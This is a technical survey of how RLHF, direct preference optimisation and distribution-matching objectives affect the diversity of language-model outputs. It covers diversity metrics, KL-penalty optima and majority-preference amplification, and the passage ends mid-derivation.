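# Output diversity under reward-maximising RLHF, direct preference methods and distribution matching

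## The training objectives and the measures of diversity

Output diversity is the variety among a language model's responses, either to the same prompt given many times or to different prompts. Developers first pretrain a model to predict a large body of text, then train it further to give answers that people prefer or that pass a check of correctness. Researchers want to know whether this further training narrows the range of what the model produces, and whether a different training objective would narrow it less. Diversity matters to a novelist who wants ten different plots and to a programmer who samples a hundred solutions in the hope that one works. It also affects whose opinions a widely used model expresses.

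### From a distribution over responses to RLHF

A language model generates a response by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on training from human feedback. Multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to these tokens gives the probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x*. The model therefore defines a distribution over all possible responses, written π(*y*|*x*), which researchers call the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

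A user sees only one draw at a time from a policy's distribution over responses. Suppose a policy answers a request for a cat's name with "Luna" 60% of the time and spreads the other 40% over hundreds of names. Someone who asks once and gets "Luna" cannot tell this policy from one that always answers "Luna". The policy that always answers "Luna" is a case of mode collapse, the concentration of probability on one or a few kinds of response. The temperature setting also affects the draw, without any retraining. Values below 1 favour the most probable tokens even more, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. A fair comparison of two models' variety must therefore account for temperature.

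Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual training pipeline in three phases. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first: the pretrained model learns to predict good example responses token by token. In the second phase the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, human labellers pick the better one of each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any response a numerical score *r*. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices:

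$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Labellers choose the first answer 50% of the time when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. The formula assumes that all labellers share one score for each answer. If 70% of choices favour one answer, the fitted difference is about 0.85, whether each labeller chooses that answer 70% of the time or 30% of labellers always choose the other one.

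The third phase is the reinforcement learning that gives RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) its name. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward over prompts *x* from a dataset *D*. The second is a penalty for diverging from the reference model π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. The coefficient β scales the penalty. If the policy makes a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, the penalty for that response is β × 2.3. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*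 (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) uses a β of 0.05, which makes this penalty about 0.12 points of reward.

The first term does not reward variety, because a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer earns the highest expected reward. Any incentive to vary the answers has to come from the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is included to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to maintain diversity by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers.

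The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as a unit test, instead of human judgement. Developers often use these verifiable rewards in mathematics and programming. Current pipelines combine several of these methods. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines one that starts with SFT, continues with direct preference optimisation, and ends with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with no KL penalty in the last stage.

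### DPO, distribution matching and the two directions of KL

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, which lets them express a response's reward through the policy itself, as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. When they put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula the shared term cancels, which leaves a loss that training can minimise directly on a fixed set of preference pairs:

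$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The labeller preferred *y_w* to *y_l*. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the other reduces the loss to 0.63. Cutting the preferred response to a half of its initial probability and the other to an eighth gives the same loss, because the ratio between the two changes by the same factor of four. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that the loss depends only on the margin, so the preferred response can become less probable while the loss improves. When both responses become less probable, the probability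 they lose must go to responses outside the pair.

In distribution matching, the designer specifies a target distribution over responses, and training reduces the gap between the policy and that target. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of requiring that half of all generated texts mention women, which no score for a single text can express.

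Training needs a measure of the gap, and KL divergence offers two, because it is not symmetric. For a policy π and a target *p*,

$$\text{reverse KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}, \qquad \text{forward KL} = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Reverse KL averages over the policy's outputs, while forward KL averages over the target's. The table compares two imperfect policies with a target that gives probability 0.49 to each of two good kinds of answer, A and B, and 0.02 to nonsense. It uses natural logarithms.

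| | A | B | Nonsense | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow policy | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| Broad policy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Reverse KL favours the narrow policy. It averages over the policy's own responses, and the narrow policy rarely produces B, so the missing B answers barely affect the average, whereas the broad policy is penalised for the 40% of its responses that are nonsense. Forward KL favours the broad policy, because almost half of the target's answers are of kind B and the narrow policy gives them almost no probability. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

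GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the labels apply only when the policy family is too rigid to reproduce the target. A flexible enough policy can match the target exactly, as in the first row of the table, where both divergences are zero. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) make the same point about a whole family of divergences in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. These divergences all share one optimum when the model can represent the target, but can lead to different solutions when it cannot.

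The older methods can also be described in terms of forward and reverse KL. SFT minimises a forward KL from its example data, as Lambert notes. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty minimises a reverse KL to the reference model reweighted towards high-reward outputs. The reverse-KL description does not apply to reinforcement learning without the penalty.

### Measuring variety

A single measure of diversity is not enough, because replies can vary in wording without varying in meaning. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) distinguish diversity of form, which is variation in wording, from diversity of content, which is variation in meaning. They had crowdworkers answer the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set of replies includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Blah, you didn't miss anything",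 which give the same message in different words. Another set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "You won't believe what happened!", which disagree about what happened.

The simplest measures are based only on form. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, and the distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams in a set of responses divided by the total number. The first three replies contain eleven words and the other three contain ten, with no word repeated within either set. Both sets therefore get the maximum score of 1.0 on single words, so the score does not distinguish them.

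Distinct-n also penalises length, since a longer text has more chances to repeat a word. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, propose a correction, the expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD). It divides the number *N* of distinct tokens by the number that *C* random draws from a vocabulary of *V* equally likely tokens would yield, where *C* is the length of the text:

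$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, 1,000 random draws yield about 632 distinct tokens. A 1,000-token text with 400 distinct tokens therefore has an uncorrected score of 0.40 and an EAD of 0.63. The correction helps compare training methods whose answers differ in length. However, it assumes that all tokens are equally likely, which is far from true of real words, and it still measures only wording. Kirk and colleagues average EAD over n-grams of one to five tokens.

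Sentence-BERT distance is meant to measure how much responses differ in meaning. Sentence-BERT is a neural network that converts each sentence into a vector, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings over all pairs of responses. It is near 0 when all responses mean nearly the same thing and near 1 when they are mostly unrelated.

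Sentences on the same subject can lie close together in such a space even when they contradict each other, so a third measure scores contradiction directly. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, run an NLI classifier on every pair of responses in both directions and add 1 for each contradiction, 0 for each neutral pair and −1 for each entailment. Three responses make six ordered pairs, so two contradictions, three neutral pairs and one entailment would give a score of 2 − 1 = 1. A contradictory pair such as "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really" should raise the score, but "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" should not. Karouzos and colleagues use a rescaled version in which 0 means that the responses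 all entail one another, 1 means neutrality and anything above 1 means net contradiction. High values need careful interpretation on factual questions, where two contradictory answers cannot both be right.

The Vendi score expresses variety as a number of different outputs. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where the effective number of species in a population depends on how evenly its members divide among the species. They build a matrix *K* of the similarities between all pairs of *n* outputs, compute the eigenvalues λ of *K*/*n*, which are non-negative and sum to one, and take the exponential of their entropy:

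$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Identical outputs score 1, and *n* wholly dissimilar outputs score *n*. Suppose ten outputs fall into two kinds, with similarity 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds. A five-five split scores 2.0, and a nine-one split scores 1.4. Several works interpret the score this way, including *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* in its 2026 taxonomy of diversity measures. The result depends on the similarity function. If the function compares wording, the score counts different wordings. Karouzos and colleagues use Sentence-BERT similarities, so their score counts different meanings.

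Each of these measures scores a set of responses, and the choice of set matters as much as the choice of measure. Kirk and colleagues sample 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measure per-input diversity by scoring each group of 16 and averaging the 500 results. They measure across-input diversity by taking one response from each group and scoring those 500 together. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but a distinctive one for each prompt, has no per-input diversity and high across-input diversity. A model that uses the same five-paragraph essay structure for every subject loses across-input diversity, even if its essays on any one subject differ.

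None of the measures assesses the quality of a response. Random sentences would score as varied in both wording and meaning, which is why *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) advises against judging diversity without considering quality.

Where a program can check answers, pass@k brings the two together. It is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing *n* samples for each problem, counting the *c* correct ones and averaging over problems the quantity

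$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. If one of four answers is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Suppose one model has a 0.5 probability of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At *k* = 10 the first reaches 0.999 and the second stays at 0.5, because its further attempts repeat the same successes and failures. Pass@k is still an indirect measure of diversity, since ten copies of one correct program score as well as ten different correct programs.

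### Variety, calibration and minority preferences

Discussions of "diversity" tend to conflate three properties: variety of outputs, calibration and coverage of minority preferences. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match either how often its answers are right or how often each answer ought to appear. Researchers measure it with separate scores, such as calibration error and the Brier score. Coverage of minority preferences is whether the responses that a smaller group wants still have a reasonable probability. When that probability falls almost to zero, researchers call it preference collapse.

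Variety and calibration are separate properties. A weather assistant that always answers "70%" in the same words on a certain kind of day has no variety, but it is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 70% of such days. An assistant that always rolls a four when simulating a die is very poorly calibrated, even if it varies its wording by adding a new joke each time.

On questions of opinion, too, a model can have one of these properties without the others. In a hypothetical town, 70% of residents want to spend a surplus on roads and 30% on a library, and four models are asked what the town should do. The first gives ten different arguments, all for roads, so it scores well on variety but leaves out the minority view. The second has only two stock sentences, and recommends roads 70% of the time and the library 30%. It matches the town's opinion exactly, and its Vendi score is 1.8 if the sentences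 count as wholly dissimilar. The third uses the same two sentences equally often, which raises the score to 2.0 but makes the match worse. The fourth always gives the same answer, which presents both cases fairly, so residents on both sides find their view in it even though its samples don't vary.

Matching human frequencies is not always the right target. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe. They argue that a model should know that the belief is common but should not assert it in half of its answers. Doing so would match human opinion but make half of the answers wrong.

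## Theory: what the optimal policies of RLHF and DPO look like

The exact solution of the RLHF objective is the policy that training would reach if the model could represent any distribution and the optimisation were perfect. It helps separate two possible explanations for lost diversity, that the optimal policy is itself narrow or that training does not reach it.

### The optimum of RLHF

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises

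$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since *r*(*y*) equals β log *e*^(*r*(*y*)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators summed to one. Dividing them by their sum *Z* turns them into a distribution π\* and leaves a constant behind:

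$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Only the first term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so *J* is highest when π = π\*. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by *e*^(*r*/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues give this proof and conclude that RLHF with a KL penalty is already a form of distribution matching. The designer sets the target distribution indirectly, through the reward, the reference model and β.

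In a comparison of two responses *Z* cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

### Amplification of majority preferences

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply this result to people who disagree. Suppose a fraction *p* of labellers prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂. A well-fitted Bradley-Terry reward model reproduces that fraction, so σ(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)) = *p*, which means that the exponential of the reward difference is *p*/(1 − *p*). Putting this into the ratio gives

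$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The optimal policy raises the population's preference to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100.

Suppose 80% of people prefer one response, 20% prefer the other, and the reference model gives both the same probability. At β = 1, the optimal policy matches the 4 to 1 odds among people and gives the majority's response 80% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds become 4¹⁰ to 1, so the minority's response appears about once in a million answers. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the majority's response for other splits.

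| Share of people who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

These figures assume rewards in the units of the Bradley-Terry fit. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so rescaling the reward changes the power, and a value of β means little without the scale of the reward.

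With more than two responses, the result requires a stronger assumption, the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to choices from a longer list. Slocum and colleagues show that *p* then becomes the share of people who like a response best. In their hypothetical survey on how to reduce income inequality, four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference model, the formula assigns the most popular policy a probability of 99.996%. The formula does not cover preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, because no reward function fits them.

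The KL penalty is the objective's only incentive for variety. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that without it even a 51% to 49% preference makes the optimal policy give the majority's answer every time. The policy amplifies majority preferences because the penalty's weight is small relative to the reward, although Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the penalty itself. They are right that a single coefficient controls both how strongly the penalty encourages entropy (an even spread of probability) and how close it keeps the policy to the reference model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each effect its own coefficient.

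Amplification can also be useful when raters disagree by mistake, although the formula amplifies the majority preference in the same way when the disagreement is real. Raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons between chatbot replies, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. If four raters in five recognise the correct answer and the fifth makes a mistake, a policy that almost always gives the correct answer is better than one that reproduces the mistake.

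### Small reward gaps and equal rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues use the probability ratio to work out when the optimal policy is multimodal, meaning that it gives every high-reward response a high probability. If the reference model gives two responses the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy is exp(reward gap / β). With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as probable as the other. With the β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used in their experiments, the same gap makes it about 7.4 times as probable.

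This effect is especially likely with learned reward models, which rarely give two paraphrases exactly the same score. If β is small enough, even an accidental difference in score makes the optimal policy put nearly all its probability on one wording.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which of them dominates. GX-Chen and colleagues built a toy problem with 100 possible outputs, two of them good. One had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a reference probability of 0.26%. According to the formula, the lower-reward output is four times as probable as the other at β = 0.5. The two are equally probable at β = 0.132, and at β = 0.01 the higher-reward output is about ten billion times as probable. In training runs, the higher-reward output became the more probable one between β = 0.15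 and β = 0.10. The balance between these two outputs gets worse as β moves away from the equal-probability value in either direction, so a stronger penalty does not always increase variety.

Verifiable rewards usually give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. The exponential then equals 1 for any two correct answers, so they keep the ratio they had under the reference model, whatever β is. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time and by a rarer method 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. With a small β, the optimal policy makes almost no errors and uses the common method about 75% of the time and the rarer one about 25%, which is still a ratio of 3 to 1.

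In absolute terms, though, the rarer method has become more probable, rising from 10% to 25%. For every problem that the reference model can sometimes solve, the optimal policy under rewards of this kind is more likely to answer correctly, so its pass@k is also higher for every *k*. Several experiments have found that pass@k falls after such training, but this optimum cannot be the cause.

### The dispute over reverse KL

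RLHF minimises the reverse KL from the policy to π\*, as derived above. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that reverse KL is "mode-seeking" only when the policy is too rigid to reproduce its target. They therefore reject many researchers' explanation that RLHF loses diversity because reverse KL is mode-seeking. In their example, the target has two peaks. A bell curve fitted with reverse KL covers only one, but a distribution with a separate adjustable probability for each output reproduces both with either forward or reverse KL.

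Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take the opposite view. They train a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, with a reward of 1 for a valid proof. They prove that as β approaches zero, π\* approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its correct answers unchanged. Because this target keeps all the reference model's correct solutions, they conclude that the loss of diversity comes from using reverse KL to approach it.

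Both papers describe the same target, since GX-Chen and colleagues' equal-reward result describes the filtered reference model. The two groups disagree about whether to call it diverse. If one correct method is a thousand times as probable as another, GX-Chen and colleagues count the target as collapsed because a good answer has a low probability, while Kruszewski and colleagues count it as diverse because no correct answer has been removed. This disagreement applies only when rewards are either 0 or 1. With graded rewards from a reward model, a small β not only filters out bad answers but also makes the target itself narrow.

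The claim that reverse KL causes the loss of diversity applies to policies that do not reach the target. Kruszewski and colleagues give two possible reasons why the choice of divergence would matter for such policies, and leave open which is correct. The first is that the model cannot represent the target, so each divergence leads to a different compromise. This is plausible for hard proofs, because to reproduce the filtered distribution token by token, a model would have to know at every step how likely each continuation is to end in a valid proof. The second is that the divergences lead training through different intermediate policies, even if the end point is the same. Kruszewski and colleagues propose to separate the two explanations by starting with a divergence close to forward KL and moving gradually towards reverse KL. If the final model were more diverse than one trained near reverse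 KL throughout, the path of training would matter.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the path directly, for training that maximises expected reward with no KL penalty. In their simplified model each possible answer *i* has its own adjustable score, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities *p*. Gradient ascent then changes the ratio between two answers at the rate

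$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where the advantage *a* is an answer's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the formula multiplies it by each answer's probability, so the more probable answer pulls further ahead.

In the example with two correct methods at 30% and 10%, the ratio starts at 3 to 1. Under this equation, it reaches 8 to 1 when the policy is right 90% of the time, 24 to 1 at 99%, and 74 to 1 at 99.9%. The drift slows as errors disappear, because both advantages shrink towards zero, but it never reverses. The optimum with a KL penalty would keep the ratio at 3 to 1.

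Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call this collapse inevitable under any optimiser or regularisation. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's and makes π\* the optimum again. The drift between equally rewarded answers also depends on how ordinary gradient ascent acts on softmax scores. Natural gradient ascent, which corrects for this, would leave the two methods at 3 to 1.

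Even so, the analysis is relevant to current practice, because developers often train on verifiable rewards without any penalty. Karouzos and colleagues' pipeline ended with a stage of this kind, and Kruszewski and colleagues set β to zero by default. Without a penalty, every policy that is always correct earns the maximum reward, whether it uses one method or a hundred. Maximising the reward therefore doesn't determine how diverse the policy will be, which depends instead on the path training takes.

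The training path can also matter with a penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer with a random choice of 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The closed form gives the same ratio of 1s to 2s for every random seed and every β, so any run that settled on 2 was not at the optimum. Their theory of the optimum therefore does not fully explain these results.

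### DPO's shared optimum and its failure on finite data

DPO leads to the same ideal policy as RLHF. Suppose that many labellers compare *y*₁ with *y*₂ and a fraction *p* choose *y*₁. Write *m* for the margin inside the DPO loss, which is β log(π/π_ref) for *y*₁ minus the same quantity for *y*₂. The average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest when σ(*m*) = *p*. The reward model in RLHF satisfies the same condition, so the policy's odds are again the reference odds times (*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the power 1/β. An 80% to 20% preference at β = 0.1 again becomes a million to one. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that DPO loses no generality by dropping the separate reward model, since some policy corresponds to every set of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can express. The theory of the optimum therefore gives no reason to expect more diversity from DPO than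 from RLHF at the same β.

A direct method with a different loss can have a different optimum. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method by Azar and colleagues that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. Its squared loss draws the margin towards ½ for each labelled pair. If 80% of labels favour one response and 20% the other, the best margin is 0.8 × ½ − 0.2 × ½ = 0.3. With a coefficient of 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the odds are *e*^(0.3/0.1) = *e*³, or about 20 to 1, and the minority's response keeps almost 5% of the probability. With a coefficient of 0.01, the odds rise to about 10¹³ to 1, so IPO weakens the amplification but does not remove it.

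Real preference datasets seldom contain many judgements of the same pair. If one person judges a pair once, the observed preference for the chosen response is 100%, and no finite margin *m* makes σ(*m*) equal to 1. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, credit Azar and colleagues with observing that Bradley-Terry then implies an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy therefore gives the rejected response zero probability for any β.

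Fisch and colleagues consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a model that can adjust the probability of each response separately. They prove that the DPO loss approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of the rejected responses fall to zero and the preferred ones keep some probability, however little. For example, one policy might give two preferred responses a probability of about 0.5 each, while another gives them about 0.001 each and puts the other 99.8% on text that appears nowhere in the data. If each rejected response is a billion times less probable than its preferred partner under both policies, the two policies have the same loss. Changing β affects how quickly training approaches such a state but does not rule it out.

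Two results on the gradient describe how training gets there. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's update has a weight of σ(−*m*), which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.05 once the margin *m* reaches 3. The weight on a correctly ordered pair therefore shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) derives that the loss reduces the probability of rejected responses faster than it increases that of preferred ones. The slope of the loss with respect to the ratio between a response's probability and its probability under the reference model is inversely proportional to that ratio. When the preferred response's ratio is four times the rejected one's, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected one's ratio. The paper's argument is theoretical and includes no experiments.

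On finite data, the theory makes DPO's diversity hard to predict, but not necessarily low. The loss is the same whether the probability taken from rejected responses spreads over thousands of unseen answers or lands on a single one. Real training also differs from the theory, because networks share parameters between responses and developers stop training long before margins become infinite. Fisch and colleagues nevertheless argue that their assumptions are realistic, because models have far more parameters than there are labelled pairs.

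An unregularised reward model fitted to the same single judgements would also have infinite gaps. Fisch and colleagues argue for keeping a separate reward model because developers can regularise it before they train the policy, so that the KL penalty is weighed against finite rewards. Other researchers add further penalties to DPO itself. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) cites two such variants, one with a chi-squared penalty and one with an added SFT loss. Their guarantees cover over-optimisation, where a policy exploits flaws in what it has learned from limited data, but not variety.

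### Dependence on the reference model under other divergences

Xiao and colleagues study when RLHF reproduces human preferences exactly, assuming the reward model represents those preferences perfectly. With the KL penalty, an exact match across all prompts requires β = 1 and a uniform reference model. A pretrained language model is never uniform, because it assigns far higher probability to sensible text than to gibberish.

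Suppose 80% of people prefer *y*₂, but the reference model favours *y*₁ by 9 to 1. At β = 1 the odds for *y*₂ are 4/9, so the optimal policy produces *y*₂ only 31% of the time. At β = 0.1 the odds become 4¹⁰/9, or more than 100,000 to one. Reducing β makes the policy depend less on the reference model, but it does so by amplifying the majority's preference.

Some researchers have proposed replacing the KL penalty with another *f*-divergence, a family of measures that includes both directions of KL. Each member has its own convex function *f*, which it applies to the probability ratio π/π_ref. Xiao and colleagues show that the reference model stays in the solution. For divergences that keep every probability above zero, the optimum has the form

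$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\;g\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where *g* is the inverse of the derivative of *f*, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the usual penalty *g* is an exponential. Other choices change how strongly the reward counts, but the factor π_ref remains, and a response with a reference probability near zero tends to stay there. Xiao and colleagues add that with any divergence other than the usual KL, even β = 1 and a uniform reference model do not give an exact match.

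The choice of divergence still affects how much amplification occurs. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under a forward KL penalty is β π_ref(*y*)/(Λ − *r*(*y*)), where Λ is a constant larger than any reward. For the 80% to 20% preference with a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the minority's response keeps 3.5% of the probability, compared with one in a million under reverse KL. At β = 0.01 it keeps 0.36%, compared with about one in 10⁶⁰. The same β may not be an equally strong penalty in both cases, but as β falls, the minority's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under forward KL and exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore understate the difference between the two penalties when they conclude that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards, and not on the type of KL.

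Xiao and colleagues show that this dependence can cause preference collapse. If the reference model gives one of two responses almost no probability, the optimal policy does the same, even when many people prefer that response. They generated pairs of responses with two small language models and found that the reference model often gave one response almost all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length cause this. If each token has a probability of about one half, an answer ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less probable. Such a gap between two texts reveals little about the opinions in them, because a model can express the same opinion in many texts of different lengths.

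### What the theory cannot show

None of these results proves that RLHF makes a model less diverse than SFT. The reference model is normally the SFT model, and the optimal policy can be more varied than that model. Suppose the SFT model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and 55% of people prefer the rarer one. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives each answer about half the time. Whether RLHF narrows or broadens a model's answers to a given prompt depends on how the reward relates to the probabilities the SFT model already gives them, so the only way to find out is to measure it.

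The formulas give probabilities for exact strings of text, whereas users care about kinds of answer. The probability of a kind, such as arguments for building a library, is the sum of the probabilities of all texts of that kind. The 80% to 20% calculation carries over to kinds only if all texts of one kind have about the same reward. If rewards vary within a kind, a small β favours the kind that contains the highest-scoring text, even if typical texts of that kind score worse than those of other kinds.

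The derivation treats each prompt separately, so it does not show whether a model will start to answer different questions in the same style. This can happen because one set of parameters produces all the answers. Diversity across inputs could therefore fall even if the optimal distribution for each prompt were broad.

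## Theory: objectives that match a target distribution

RLHF with a KL penalty already matches a distribution, since its optimum is the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward. Korbak and colleagues object that this leaves the designer little choice, because the target always has the same form and the penalty coefficient β has no clear meaning. The alternative is to specify the target first and then choose a divergence to minimise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that these two choices can fail separately, since the target may not reflect what people want, or training may stop far from a good target.

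Korbak, Perez and Buckley also argue that RLHF succeeds because of distribution matching rather than reward maximisation. Maximising reward without a penalty reduces the model's output to a few high-scoring texts, while some methods that minimise a divergence without maximising reward work well. This shows that a penalty is necessary for variety, but it is not sufficient, because a small β makes the target distribution narrow.

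An example helps compare the proposed targets. A base model answers a mathematics problem wrongly with probability 0.5 and gives three different correct answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.4, 0.08 and 0.02.

### The base model without its wrong answers

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, define their target model by constraints on its output. A constraint can apply to every text ("all texts are about sport") or to the distribution as a whole ("half of the texts mention a female character"). They choose, from the distributions that satisfy the constraints, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, so that the result keeps the base model's fluency.

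When every answer has to pass a check, let *b*(*y*) be 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest. The closest distribution is then

$$p(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,b(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,b(y)$$

where *Z* is the base model's pass rate. It is 0.5 in the example, so the probabilities of the correct answers double to 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04.

An identity from information geometry shows that no other distribution is closer. For any distribution *c* that satisfies the constraints,

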